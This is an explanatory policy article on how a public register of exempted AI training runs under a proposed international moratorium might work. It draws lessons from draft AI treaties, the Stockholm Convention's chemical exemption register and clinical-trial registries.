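# Public registers of exempted AI training runs and the limits of transparency

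## What would be exempted, and who would read the register

A register of exempted AI training runs would be the official list of exceptions to a moratorium on large-scale AI training. A moratorium here is an agreement between states that bans training runs above a set size, for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Signatories would probably still want to allow some large runs, for safety research or medicine for example. The register would record who holds each exemption and for what purpose. Anyone could read part of each record, called the public entry. Only the authority that grants exemptions (the granting body), inspectors and perhaps certain governments could read the rest, called the confidential file.

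In December 2026 no moratorium was in force and no register of exempted training runs existed. Calls for a slowdown or a halt had grown louder that autumn. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies in September to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly supported the request. On 29 September civil society organisations demanded an immediate global moratorium in a joint statement, reproduced in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

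The fullest draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will to adopt the articles does not yet exist.

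### Why a ban by size needs exceptions

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the computation that sets them. A program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights slightly. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish two units that are easy to confuse. FLOP is the number of operations in a whole run, while FLOPS is the number of operations per second, which measures the speed of the hardware. The training bans in the draft agreements are limits on FLOP.

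The people who propose FLOP limits acknowledge that FLOP is a proxy for danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer it to tests of what a model can do because such tests miss failures nobody thought to look for, and because a regulator can apply a FLOP limit before the model exists. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

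A training run's size can overstate or understate its risk. A very large run may produce a low-risk system, such as one for driving cars, and the ban would still cover it. Exemptions let such runs proceed. They also make a moratorium less difficult politically. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that broad restrictions would forgo many of AI's benefits, which is why most proposals plan to end the restrictions eventually. An exemption makes some of those benefits available sooner.

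Runs below the limit can produce more capable models each year, because better algorithms get more capability from the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match after one year what had previously taken 3×10^24, roughly the size of the run behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Any fixed limit therefore goes out of date, and each revision would change which runs need an exemption.

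The length of the register would depend heavily on the compute limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a figure. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs from 10^24 FLOP, and Al Ramiah and colleagues from 10^25. The other two proposals would require a licence from 10^25 and ban runs from 10^27. A medical developer would seldom need to apply for an exemption if the ban began at 10^27, but applications could be common if it began at 10^24, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed that size by mid-2025.

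### The training article and its carveouts

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues does not regulate training runs below 10^22 FLOP. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the 10^22 threshold by accident.

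For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state concerned must report to a new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, before the run starts. The report includes all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve in writing. The developer may use only techniques on the agency's whitelist. During the run, the agency can ask for copies of the model and can order a pause.

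The article bans training above 10^24 FLOP outright. The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10^23 FLOP, because many large models are already free to download and their owners could otherwise keep improving them.

A single paragraph deals with exemptions, which the draft calls carveouts. The agency may grant them for medical technology, driverless vehicles, AI safety evaluations and anything else its Director-General considers safe. The United States and China, the founding members of an Executive Council above the agency, can each veto the decision. An exemption may allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give a class of smaller runs a presumption of approval. The article sets no test for what counts as safe, no expiry date for exemptions and no duty to give reasons.

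Driving and medicine fit the rest of the draft well, since Article VIII encourages work on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive abilities. Safety evaluation fits less well. Testers usually examine a finished model, and would need a large training run only if they had to build a powerful model, or train an existing one much further, to study it. Such a run could produce exactly the sort of model that the moratorium is meant to prevent. Only the Director-General's judgement and the two vetoes limit the category of other safe activities. A government or company trying to disguise a prohibited run would probably present it as safety evaluation or as one of these other safe activities.

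Whether a run holds an exemption can determine whether its hardware may be attacked. Under Article II, AI development that breaks the limits of Article IV without the agency's explicit authorisation is presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Article XII permits any party to respond to such an attempt, as a last resort, with cyber sabotage or military action against the hardware.

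### Who would learn of an exemption

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a related draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same FLOP thresholds and the same kinds of exemption, but it spreads power more widely. Its Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The two drafts differ even more in their rules on information.

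| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on an exemption | The agency, subject to an American or Chinese veto | The agency, after a two-thirds vote of the council |
| Effect of the agency's silence on a reported run | None: both inspectors must sign | Approval after 30 days, unless the agency extends the period |
| Who receives information about declared runs | The United States and China | Nobody, unless the agency finds a violation; then all parties |
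| Duty to publish exemptions | None | None |

Under Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency gives the two leading powers everything it receives or generates and "does not filter or withhold information". Read literally, this would let the Chinese government see the confidential file on an American company's exempted run, and the reverse. The draft partly limits this by requiring supervision of access to training data and banning the removal of data from the site.

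In the book's draft, the agency keeps what it knows about declared runs secret. The reporting duty in *Article IV*, on training, covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An exempted run above 10^24 FLOP takes place under the agency's "oversight", but it is unclear whether it counts as a declared run and so falls under the secrecy rule. The council members who vote on the exemption would presumably have to see some description of the run, but the draft does not specify what they would see or whether they could share it.

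Neither draft's training article requires anyone to publish anything, and the other articles add little. Both drafts require states to send the agency a register of their large chip clusters and update it every 90 days. The agency in the draft by Scher and colleagues must pass that register on to the United States and China, but neither draft makes it public. Both require the agency to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. Article XIII in each lets the Director-General inform the public where this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction, but does not require it. The only duty to publish is in Article XII, which requires a state that takes forcible action against an AI project to issue a public statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. The agency has no similar duty when it lets a data centre exceed the limit.

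This may be an omission more than a decision. Both drafts leave much of their detail to annexes, and public lists of exemptions from international bans already exist, for example under the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants. Scher and colleagues also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports even though its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets. Their sketch of how states might build up to the full agreement includes "limited public disclosures" about emerging risks, and later a yearly confidential exchange between the United States and China. The exchange would cover the purpose, capabilities and hardware of important AI systems and the location of data centres, but not weights or algorithms.

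The gap could do harm even if no one abused an exemption. Suppose a party with no seat on the council detects a large training run through its own intelligence service. Under either draft it may treat an unauthorised run as an attempt to build superintelligence, but it has no list showing whether the agency authorised this one. It can raise a concern, which the other state must acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days, but until then it has only suspicion. Telling every party that an exemption exists, even without technical detail, would remove this danger.

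### The readers and what they want

Rival states want to know whether the other side's exemptions are genuine and what the other side is learning, and a register entry may help with both. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A very large run labeled as safety research would attract similar suspicion. If Washington and Beijing already receive the confidential files, they learn nothing new from the public entries. If the agency shares nothing, as in the book's draft, public entries could become their main official source on each other's exempted runs.

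Smaller states have the weakest access. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council may invite selected parties to its deliberations and show them sensitive material, but nobody else has a right to see it. Smaller states want evidence that the powers with a veto do not reserve exemptions for their own companies. Those that hope to apply for exemptions also want to know what kinds of request have succeeded. Their attention may help the agreement as a whole. Finke concludes that under a moratorium in which no state can switch off another's chips, the main reason to comply would be the damage a violation would do to a government's reputation. That damage would occur only if others could tell a violation from a permitted run.

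Competing companies want assurance that an exempted run stays within its stated purpose. A company that secretly used a medical exemption to train a better general-purpose model would gain a large advantage while its competitors were paused. Fortune (2026) reported that a July 2026 letter on slowing AI called for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Competitors are also the readers best able to turn a technical detail in the register into a product.

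Journalists and civil society organisations want information they can use to question a decision from outside. A journalist with a tip about a data centre may need only a name, a place and a date to start. The organisations behind the September 2026 statement want considerably more. Under the text that Media Rights Agenda published, one condition for lifting the moratorium is that companies disclose their spending on AI development and on safety, along with serious incidents, identified risks, failed tests and corrective action. Most of this information arises during or after a run, so a register that recorded only the grant of an exemption would omit most of what these organisations have asked for.

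Publication can do harm in three ways. It can weaken commercial secrecy by revealing a company's plans, partners or data to competitors. It can weaken national security, because the location and capacity of a facility, or the purpose of a government's project, can help a spy or a saboteur. Entries can also add up to a capability roadmap that shows rivals which methods work, what they cost and what a developer will attempt next. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and with a lead that short, even a modest hint about what to try next could be valuable.

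## How a public register of exemptions works: the Stockholm Convention

Unlike either draft AI agreement, the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lived toxic chemicals, has a public register of exemptions from an international ban. The treaty took effect in May 2004 and had 186 parties in 2025, according to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which records UN environmental talks. Annex A lists chemicals that the parties must eliminate, and Annex B lists those they must restrict. The parties add chemicals at a regular meeting called the Conference of the Parties. If a use of a chemical has no good substitute yet, a state may register an exemption for a limited time under the rules in the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions*.

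### From listing to registration

South Korea's exemption for firefighting foam has passed through most of the stages. The foam contains PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) or related compounds, a widely used group of industrial chemicals. In 2019 the Conference listed the group for elimination and allowed eight kinds of exemption. One covers foam already installed in systems for fighting liquid-fuel fires.

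At that point the Conference had only decided which uses could qualify for an exemption, and a state that wanted one still had to notify the treaty's secretariat in writing. South Korea registered the foam and nine other entries for PFOA, including photographic films and medical implants.

According to the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*, the secretariat checks before publishing an entry that an authorised government body sent the form, that the format is right, that the treaty offers the exemption, and that the information is clear and complete. It does not check whether the state needs the exemption. The parties to the convention decide together on a category, and each state then registers itself. In the AI drafts, by contrast, an agency would decide on exemptions and some governments could block them.

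States register exemptions on behalf of their companies, and much of the detail stays with the national government. *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions available* (2026), from South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment, gave companies 30 days to apply for exemptions on three groups of chemicals. Each company had to describe its products, name the manufacturer and the countries of import and export, and give evidence for not using a safer alternative. The department would then review the answers and register any exemptions for the whole country. The public entries contain much less detail. South Africa's existing entries include a remark that they summarise applications from various companies, but they don't name any. Argentina gives only the number of companies that asked for an exemption, three for semiconductors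 and five for car parts.

### What an entry contains

Article 4 of the treaty, reproduced in the Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*, requires the register to be open to the public and to include three lists:

- the types of exemption that the annexes offer
- the parties that hold each one
- the expiry date of each registration

The register pages go further. The PFOA page of the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* also has columns for the estimated quantity, the purpose, the reason and any remarks. So do the page for UV-328, which protects plastics from ultraviolet light, in the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* and the page for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, in the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*. These are some of the entries:

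| State | Exempted use | Expiry | Quantity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | PFOA in installed firefighting foam | 2 June 2030 | Not provided | More time to find alternatives and treat waste |
| Japan | PFOA in implantable medical devices | 26 February 2030 | About 44 tonnes a year | An alternative eye implant is still in development |
| Japan | Dechlorane Plus in heat insulators for defence | 26 February 2030 | About 1 ton a year | No other material will do |
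| Argentina | PFOA in medical devices | 6 April 2028 | Unknown | The health ministry does not know whether any devices contain it |
| Türkiye | UV-328 in blood collection tubes | 25 February 2030 | Not provided | National data not yet available |

In the three lists that Article 4 requires, nearly every row has a state, a use and an end date. The other columns are much less informative. The lists contain 73 unexpired entries, counting eight Korean ones due to end on 2 June 2026, and only seven of the 73 include a quantity. Even those quantities can be hard to interpret. Japan reports about 44 tonnes a year for medical devices and the same figure for a pharmaceutical use, so a reader cannot tell whether the total is 44 tonnes or 88.

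Some of the reasons given for exemptions are also weak. South Korea gave the same reason, which refers to phasing out firefighting foam, for all ten of its PFOA entries, including those for semiconductors and medical implants. Argentina appeared not to import or use such foam, but registered the exemption in case some remained in old installations. The secretariat evidently accepts such entries as complete.

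Secrecy does not seem to be the main cause of the blanks. Many states put "unknown", which is plausible for a substance contained in imported car parts. South Korea left out quantities for PFOA, but for the flame retardant decaBDE it had earlier published a total of 647 tons a year, divided among three uses. Japan's entry for defence insulators also suggests that a government will publish the category and amount of a military use when neither reveals the design of the equipment.

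Most states have left out the information that the Stockholm Convention makes optional, which suggests that an AI register should make compulsory any field that readers depend on. A developer applying for an exempted training run would have less excuse than a state for leaving the amount of computation blank, because it has to plan that amount in advance.

### Expiry, extension and closure

A registration normally expires five years after the ban on the chemical takes effect. The ban can take effect later in some states than in others, so the same exemption can end at different times. Several PFOA exemptions ended in December 2025 for Switzerland and in June 2026 for South Korea. A state can also choose an earlier expiry date, as the European Union did when it ended its PFOA exemption for protective textiles in July 2023. The Conference has set longer limits for a few uses. One pharmaceutical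 use of a PFOA-related compound may continue until 2036, and UV-328 may remain in some replacement parts until 2044.

A state that wants to keep an exemption past its expiry date must submit a report justifying its need at least 12 months before the last Conference before that date. The secretariat circulates the report to all parties and observer organisations and collects their comments. Three months before the meeting, it sends out its own review of the technology, the costs and the alternatives. The Conference can then extend the exemption by up to five years.

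South Korea was the first state to use this process, and its file is public in the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. The secretariat circulated the original request on 8 May 2024, and South Korea submitted a revised version in December. Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru sent comments. At its 2025 meeting, the Conference extended the foam exemption by four years, to 2 June 2030, along with a matching exemption for a related chemical, PFOS.

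The papers behind the decision are more informative than the register entry. The Council of the European Union, explaining why the EU should support the request, noted that South Korea still had stockpiles of the foam and that airports, petrochemical plants and other sites might need it for large fires that the alternatives could not control. South Korea has also put the date into national law. SGS (2026), a testing company, reports that the country amended its regulations in April 2026 to allow the installed foam until June 2030, so anyone can now compare the national rule with the international one.

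Entries remain public after the exemptions end. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists the EU's former exemption for HBCD, a flame retardant in building insulation, with a quantity of 13,000 tons a year and an end date of August 2017. China's old entry for chlordane, a termite poison, records that nine enterprises could make it and six were doing so. A state can also withdraw an exemption early by writing to the secretariat. Nigeria did this in 2012 for lindane, a treatment for head lice, and the secretariat's note directs readers to the alternatives Nigeria was promoting.

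Because the register keeps expired entries, outsiders can see when a state's exemption ended and, if the use continues, ask why without needing any technical detail. If the register deleted those entries, readers could not tell an expired exemption from one that never existed.

Article 4 also bars new registrations for a type of exemption once no party is registered for it. In a decision on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, the Stockholm Convention's parties noted that no party had been registered since 18 December 2023 and that the exemptions were therefore closed. The Stockholm Convention's *Exemptions* (2025) applies the rule to further chemicals. The list of permitted uses can thus shrink without a new debate over each use. The parties would have to amend the annex to reopen a closed exemption.

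### Widening an exemption in public: UV-328

In 2025, the parties reopened a listing to add an exemption for the first time, for UV-328. They had agreed in 2023 to ban it, with exemptions for uses such as car parts and photographic paper, but not for aircraft. Ethiopia proposed an exemption for civilian and military aircraft on 25 October 2024 and sent supporting information in January 2025, as ChemRadar's *Ethiopia Proposes Amendment to Annex A of Stockholm Convention* (2025) reported.

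The proposal was public for months before the meeting, and opponents used that time to argue against it. IPEN (2025), a network of environmental groups, called it "unprecedented" and warned that no ban would seem final again. It argued that companies that had already paid to switch to safer substances would lose out, and that others would have less reason to develop them. IPEN also used the public record to question the need for the exemption. It noted that the aerospace industry had taken part in the original review and could have raised the problem then, and that Europe's chemicals regulator had received no applications for the authorisation required for continued use there.

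The amounts were very small, perhaps 8 or 9 grams per aircraft, according to a daily report from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). The European Union would accept an exemption that was as short as possible and lasted no more than five years, according to its negotiating position on EU Monitor. The Conference agreed to the change, and many delegates insisted that it must not set a precedent. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) names the aircraft parts concerned, permits use but not production, and ends the exemption by the close of 2030.

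Publicity allowed critics to check the request against what industry had told regulators earlier. It also meant that delegates had to defend an exception to a ban they had agreed only two years before. Publicity did not stop the exemption, and the published record does not show how far it influenced the terms.

The follow-up has been less impressive. The Conference asked states using the new exemption to report each year, where feasible, on quantities, applications and progress in phasing it out. The Stockholm Convention's UV-328 page shows two registrations for aircraft, from Switzerland and from Trinidad and Tobago, both with the quantity unknown. Ethiopia, which proposed the exemption, is not listed, and the register does not show whether it has yet to notify the secretariat or no longer needs the exemption.

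### What the register misses

Any serious test of need comes late, when a state asks for an extension or the Conference orders a review of a particular exemption. For the pharmaceutical use of PFOA-related compounds, the Stockholm Convention's parties invited each registered state to justify its need by 1 December 2025. A committee of experts would then report to the next Conference. By then, a state could have held its exemption for five years.

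Article 4 also excludes from the register states that rely on provisions open to every party, so the register does not show who is using those provisions. An AI register could have a similar gap if smaller training runs with a presumption of approval were not entered in it. Nobody outside the agency would then know how many of these runs there were or who owned them.

Everything else depends on states reporting their own exemptions. The Stockholm Convention's parties have had to remind one another to notify the secretariat if they want an exemption. One South Korean entry may currently be missing. Enviliance, a consultancy, reports that Korean law permits exempted uses of both Dechlorane Plus and UV-328 until July 2031, but the register lists four Korean entries for Dechlorane Plus and none for UV-328. The UV-328 page may simply not have been updated yet, but an outsider can find the mismatch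 by comparing two public documents and then ask about it.

The treaty also had no formal procedure for dealing with a state that broke the rules until 2023, when the parties agreed on a compliance mechanism after disagreeing about it since their first meeting. Before then, a suspicious or missing entry could embarrass a government but could not trigger a formal compliance process.

### Which features would suit training runs

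The Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury, has a similar public register with somewhat stricter rules. Its Article 6 requires a state that registers an exemption to explain in writing why it needs one. An exemption lasts at most five years, the parties can extend it only once, and no exemption may continue more than ten years after the phase-out date. The Stockholm Convention's Article 4 sets no limit on the number of extensions. A moratorium on AI training would probably do better to copy the mercury treaty's limit, since repeated extensions could make an exemption permanent.

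The Convention's closed list of permitted uses would work well in an AI register. A state cannot register a use that the annex does not mention, and adding one takes a public amendment, as Ethiopia found. The AI drafts, by contrast, would let the agency exempt anything its head considers safe. Requiring a published proposal and a comment period for new categories would make it harder for a government to invent one for a run it already wanted to carry out. An AI register could also easily adopt named holders, fixed end dates and a permanent record of expired entries.

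The closure rule would need changing for a register of AI training runs. Demand for a chemical declines as substitutes arrive, so an empty list is a good sign that nobody needs the exemption any more. But large safety experiments might take place years apart, so a rule that closed the category whenever no run was under way could accidentally shut out useful research.

Self-registration would be dangerous for AI. A few unnecessary tonnes of a pollutant do gradual damage, and the parties can correct the mistake at the next review, but for a training run the next review could come too late. The granting body would therefore have to assess need before the run began, much as happens under the Montreal Protocol, where experts assess requests to use the fumigant methyl bromide before the parties decide.

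A five-year exemption would also be far too long for AI training. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress at which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match the same capability after five years with 1/243 of the original computation, so an exemption with a fixed FLOP limit would permit a much more capable model at the end than at the start. An exemption for a single run, lasting months, would avoid most of this problem, but the Stockholm process for extensions, which takes at least a year, would then be too slow.

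When a chemical exemption expires, the permitted use has to stop, but an expiry date on a training exemption would limit only the training. The model would still exist, and its owner could go on using it or copy the weights.

The biggest difference between the Stockholm register and one for AI training runs is the need for secrecy. The Stockholm Convention names each banned chemical in its text, and the usual reason for an exemption is that no substitute is ready. Japan can publish that it needs a PFOA-related compound to make particles for powder inhalers without giving competitors much help. A training method is often a trade secret, and an honest account of why a safety experiment needs 10^25 FLOP might have to describe the experiment. Leaving out company names would not help much, because so few companies can afford runs of that size that the country and the purpose could be enough to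 identify the developer.

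## Registering work before it starts: clinical-trial registries

Unlike the chemicals register, which shows who holds an exemption and when it ends, a clinical-trial registry contains a plan that readers can later compare with what happened. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people. Researchers post its plan on a public website before they start and its results in the same place afterwards. The World Health Organization (WHO) page *International Clinical Trials Registry Platform (ICTRP)* defines registration as publishing an internationally agreed set of details about a trial's design, conduct and administration. The platform collects these details from accredited registries around the world. According to PAHO (2024), WHO's regional office for the Americas, researchers must register every trial before they enrol participants, even if it involves no drug or device.

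### What an advance plan makes visible

A clinical-trial registry makes the plan for each trial public before anyone knows how the trial will turn out, so readers can tell when a result is missing. Without a registry, a company could run four trials of a drug and publish only the two that went well, and doctors would have no sign that the other two took place.

An advance plan also lets readers see whether a team changed the goal of its trial. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent measures, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Without an advance plan to check against, a team could pick that measure after seeing the data and present it as the purpose of the trial.

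The WHO data set requires researchers to state the main outcome and how and when they will measure it. Its example is depression, measured on the Beck Depression Score 18 weeks after treatment ends. If the published paper reported anxiety at six weeks instead, a reader could see that the outcome had changed.

Some evidence suggests that registration changed what researchers reported. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began to spread, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two did. Comparing two periods cannot isolate the cause, since ordinary care for heart disease also improved and left new treatments less room to help. But the drop was large, and registered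 trials were much more likely to report no benefit.

### From registration to results

In the European Union, the company or institution responsible for a trial, called its sponsor, applies to the member states where the trial will take place. The main details normally become public once the first of those states decides. The sponsor then gives notice when the trial starts, pauses, restarts or ends, and when recruitment opens and closes. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023), the public website shows each notice as soon as the sponsor submits it. A substantial change to the plan needs a new decision, which also triggers publication. A summary of the results, with a version for lay readers, is due within 12 months of the end of the trial.

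The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, follows a similar sequence, but US law lets a sponsor register up to 21 days after the first participant enrols, according to MedDeviceGuide. The earliest data could therefore, in principle, exist before the plan is registered. Results are due one year after the primary completion date, which is the day researchers collect the last data on the main outcome.

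WHO's minimum data set has 24 items. Grouped by purpose, they are:

| Purpose | Items | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the trial | Registry and trial number, registration date, other identifying numbers | Whether the plan came before the work |
| Name those responsible | Funders, main sponsor, other sponsors, public contact, scientific contact | Whom to ask, and who paid |
| Describe the work | Public title, scientific title, countries, condition, treatments, criteria for participants, study type | Whether a later paper describes the same trial |
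| Fix the goals | Sample size, main outcomes, secondary outcomes | Whether the researchers changed the test after seeing the data |
| Show permission | Ethics review | Who approved the trial, and when |
| Follow progress | First enrolment, recruitment status, completion date | When results should appear |
| Report the outcome | Summary results, plan for sharing participants' data | What the researchers found |

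The last group is fairly new. WHO's *The Trial Registration Data Set (TRDS) has been expanded* (2017) records that the set grew from 20 items to 24 when WHO added ethics review, completion date, summary results and data sharing. Before that, a trial could count as fully registered even though its entry had no place for results.

### How the registries protect secrets

A new drug's composition can be valuable to competitors, and WHO's definitions allow for this. If a drug has no generic name yet, the sponsor may enter a company code or serial number and replace it later. Readers can then follow the same drug through several trials without learning what it is.

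American law goes further for medical devices. The registry withholds the details of a trial until regulators approve or clear the device, and then has 30 days to post them. The sponsor may also authorise earlier posting, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *By when will the NIH Director post clinical trial registration information*. The government therefore has a dated plan that the public cannot see. The weakness is that the rule sets no date for posting the details if the device is never approved or cleared, although sponsors have the most reason to hide failed trials.

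Sponsors can also delay results. According to the US National Library of Medicine, which runs the registry, a sponsor qualifies if the product had no approval for any use before the primary completion date and the sponsor intends to continue developing it. The sponsor must certify this before the ordinary deadline. Results are then due 30 days after the product is approved, or 30 days after a withdrawn application has gone 210 days without being resubmitted, and in any case within two years of the certification. A sponsor that certified just before the ordinary deadline could therefore withhold results for almost three years after primary completion.

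Europe started with longer delays and then reversed course. Article 81 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) makes the trial database public unless one of four grounds justifies secrecy:

- protecting personal data
- protecting commercially confidential information, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure
- protecting communication between member states while they assess an application
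- keeping supervision of the trial effective

The regulation left the timing of publication open. EMA's *Appendix, on disclosure rules, to the Functional specifications for the EU portal* (2015) set limits based on how close the drug was to the market. Sponsors could delay publishing important documents for up to seven years after the end of the earliest trials, mostly small safety studies known as phase 1, and for up to five years after phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether a treatment works. If the drug reached the market sooner, the delay ended then. EMA chose five years because that was about half the time a new medicine takes to develop, and seven because early trials begin sooner and are usually shorter.

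Even under these rules, a sponsor could not hide a trial's existence, because a restricted set of fields became public at the time of the decision. The sponsor also had to justify any deferral. EMA could still publish early in an emergency, and gave the example of TGN1412, an experimental drug that left six volunteers in London critically ill in 2006.

The system opened in January 2022, and by October 2023 EMA had decided to remove the deferrals, mostly for practical reasons. Deferrals had proved complex to manage and to keep secure, and sponsors were unsure how to use them. Sponsors were also blacking out large parts of the many documents the system did publish, and EMA observed that heavily redacted documents were of little use to anyone, including patients. The agency consulted 204 organisations and individuals, including companies, universities, regulators and patient groups.

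The new rules require fewer documents to be published, but much sooner. For trials in phases 2 and 3, the protocol (the detailed plan) is now published when the first member state decides on the trial. Inspection reports, assessment reports and regulators' questions to sponsors are never published. About 4,000 trials became searchable when the rules took effect in June 2024, according to EMA's *Faster access to clinical trial information in Europe*.

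Some information is still published late. For phase 1 trials that include only adults, the public sees the title, sponsor, sites and medical condition at the start, but not the protocol or results until 30 months after the trial ends. JD Supra points out that some of these protocols now appear later than they would have under the old rules, although the sponsor can no longer ask for a further extension. Notices of serious breaches in these trials are also delayed by 30 months, but the public learns immediately if a member state suspends a trial or revokes its permission.

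EMA's experience supports publishing a short entry early, with no redactions allowed, rather than a large, heavily redacted file. It does not show how much the old deferrals were worth to companies, because EMA gave no estimate of the commercial harm that either set of rules caused or prevented.

Research shows that drug companies learn from one another's trials. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) found that companies more than doubled their rate of dropping their own projects after a competitor abandoned a drug that used the same technology and aimed at the same market. Companies could have learned of the failure from many sources, so the study measures the value of the information, not the effect of registries. EMA's 2015 rules treated this kind of learning as a benefit because it saves patients from trials of treatments that have already failed. Under a moratorium, it would help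 rivals reach more capable AI with less wasted computation, which the parties might well consider a drawback.

### Whether anyone compares the plan with the outcome

The American results rule took full effect for trials whose results were due from January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *The Lancet*, used the registry's data to check the first 4,209 trials that had to report. Only 41% had reported within a year, and 64% had reported at all. Large companies did better than universities and other small sponsors.

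The newest official figure comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which announced in spring 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the rule had no results in the registry. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the FDA did not disclose the period it had examined or the split between drugs and devices. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*, an article by TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for publication, cites an independent tracker that puts the missing share at 21.5%. Both figures are lower than the 36% missing in the *Lancet* study, which suggests some improvement, but many of the older trials have had more years to report.

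The two recent figures differ partly because the law is hard to apply. TranspariMED explains that the FDA has to study each trial's files to determine whether the reporting duty applies. A register of exempted AI runs could avoid this problem if every public entry listed, from the day the exemption was granted, which reports the developer owed and when they were due.

Outsiders did much of the checking. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The site lists overdue trials and how many days late each one is, ranks sponsors, and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. For this, the institute needs only the dates that sponsors entered themselves.

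Finding a changed outcome takes more work than finding a missing entry, because someone has to compare the plan with the paper. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals. In 58 of them, the reported outcomes differed enough from the planned ones that the team sent the journal a correction letter. The journals published 23 of these letters. The trials were prominent and their plans were public, but the journals' own reviewers had let the differences through.

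Enforcement has been weak. FDA first sends a private warning called a pre-notice, then a formal notice of noncompliance, and 30 days later it can seek a fine. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, by the law firm McDermott, puts the maximum at $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding. The law allows up to another $10,000 for each day of delay after the 30 days, and agencies can withhold research grants. In July 2026, FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* listed eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines for any of them.

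In an earlier petition, the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines had asked for at least 250 pre-notices a year and for fines on sponsors that ignored them. FDA replied in February 2024. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reported that the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but, citing its discretion, refused to commit to fines.

On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. In a statement quoted by TranspariMED, it said that automated email made better use of its existing resources than reviewing cases one by one. Till Bruckner, TranspariMED's founder, expected the reminders to bring out hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders had worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had led work on the petition, worried that the effort was "more symbolic than substantive".

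FDA has continued to take formal action at a slow pace. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that Duchesnay and Addex Pharma received letters in October. Being named seems to have some effect even without a fine, since FDA's list shows a response letter in six of the eight earlier cases, three and a half to ten months after the notice. But a sponsor that looked at the whole record could reasonably conclude that it would probably never receive a notice.

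### Advance registration of training runs

For an exempted training run, the equivalent of a trial's main outcome would be a specific purpose and a test of whether the run had achieved it. "AI safety evaluation" would be too vague, like registering a drug trial to study "health". A better entry would state the question the developer wants to answer, the planned amount of computation, the planned end date, and what the developer will do with the model afterwards. If a company registered a run to build a model for medical images and later sold the result as a general assistant, the dated entry would show that the purpose had changed. Without it, the company could claim that it had planned the assistant all along and that the body that granted the exemption had known.

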